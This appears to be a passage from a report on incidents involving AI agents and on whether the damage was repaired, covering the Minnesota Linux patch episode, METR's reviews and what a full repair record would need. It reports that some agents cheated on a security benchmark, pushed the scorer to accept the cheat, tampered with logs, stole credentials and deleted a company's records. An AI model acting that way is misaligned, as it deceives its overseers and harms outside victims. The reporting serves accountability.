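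OpenAI has since introduced a new internal system for reporting safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). A month after that report, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. It had rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

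### The Minnesota patches

People have also run experiments on open-source maintainers without asking them. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send a handful of patches to Linux maintainers. Some contained deliberate flaws, to test whether reviewers would catch them. The researchers did not seek approval from the university's ethics board beforehand, and the board later decided that the experiment was not research on human subjects. None of the deliberately flawed patches is known to have entered Linux.

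The repair was far larger than the experiment. In April 2021, after a member of the same group sent more suspicious-looking patches, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting the university's contributions and proposed reverting 190 earlier ones. Linux developers then reviewed 435 past contributions. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported that 349 were correct and 39 needed fixing. Later changes had already fixed another 25 and made 12 irrelevant. Nine dated from before the research group existed, and the developers removed one at its author's request.

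About 80% of the review therefore went into checking patches that had been submitted in good faith. The maintainers had to check them because they no longer trusted the university to say which patches were harmless. A developer can spare a registry's staff most of this work by promptly giving them a complete list of what its agents uploaded, provided the staff still trust the developer's list. They are less likely to trust it if they first heard about the incident from someone else.

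The university's computer science department suspended the line of research and promised to examine how it was approved. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. Linux's guidelines now require researchers to get developers' explicit agreement before experimenting on them. These steps protect maintainers from future studies, but they can't restore the time developers spent reviewing the 435 patches.

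### What METR has reviewed

METR has agreed or offered to examine incidents at all three organisations, but has apparently published findings on only one, the break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Agents were found to have developed a general way to cheat on a security benchmark within four hours. According to a summary by Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the agents then worked together for days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs. The attempted tampering matters for repair because investigators who can't trust the logs can't be sure what needs repairing.

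The review contains little about the RubyGems or Medicare cases, which both came before the period it covered, June 26 to July 13 according to Redwood Research. METR, which took no payment from OpenAI, also excluded OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies from the review. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it had hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the effects on third parties, but this private check does not provide a public finding.

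METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents lasts an initial eight weeks and also covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on September 9, they ended in early November, but METR and Anthropic can extend the agreement. As of early December, METR does not appear to have published its findings.

METR has published two other reviews of Anthropic, which show how much the terms of access matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report, under an earlier arrangement. The reviewers saw much more for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping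 competitors. That reason should apply less to a list of victims and dates.

AISI said in August that it was still settling the scope of METR's review with METR, and no findings appear to have followed.

METR has also urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. According to The Decoder, the investigators would mainly ask what drove an agent's misbehaviour and how its training produced that. The answers are important for preventing further incidents, but they wouldn't establish whether anyone had cleaned up the damage.

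### A complete repair record

Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies pick one of their agents' tasks and try to reconstruct it from records alone, including the agent's instructions, the credentials it used and the outsiders it contacted. The firm also asks which records would still exist after 90 days. Australia's notice arrived a week before 90 days had passed. Anthropic's January incident emerged long after 90 days, so a victim who kept logs for only that long would no longer have had any from the incident. With 90 days of logs, RubyGems could still have checked the small June batch when researchers named OpenAI, but not the main uploads in May.

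A complete record would also follow each harm until someone had repaired it.

| Item | Already public | Apparently unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents did | The PyPI transcript, AISI's list of 19 actions and the RubyGems packages | The RubyGems agents' reasoning and the exact dates of most of Anthropic's incidents |
| Who received a notice, and when | Anthropic's notices of July 27 and the Medicare correspondence | The dates of AISI's notices and of Anthropic's later ones |
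| Exposed credentials | Descriptions of some thefts | The number exposed and the date on which each stopped working |
| Packages, accounts and other leftovers | Removals by registries, and by GitHub with AISI | A list of the mirrors, caches and collection points that someone checked for copies |
| Private data | Rough descriptions of what the agents accessed | Proof that the developers erased their copies |
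| Other people's time and money | The length of RubyGems' sign-up closure | Hours, costs and any compensation |

The row on private data is most relevant to one of Anthropic's other incidents, in which Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted some of its records. The company could restore the records if it had a backup, but Anthropic has apparently not said whether it had one.

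Developers have reasons for some of these gaps. Naming a victim can embarrass it or attract other attackers, and lawyers may object to publishing a list of losses that others could use in a claim. A developer could still publish totals without names, such as how many keys its agents obtained and how many the owners have since replaced.
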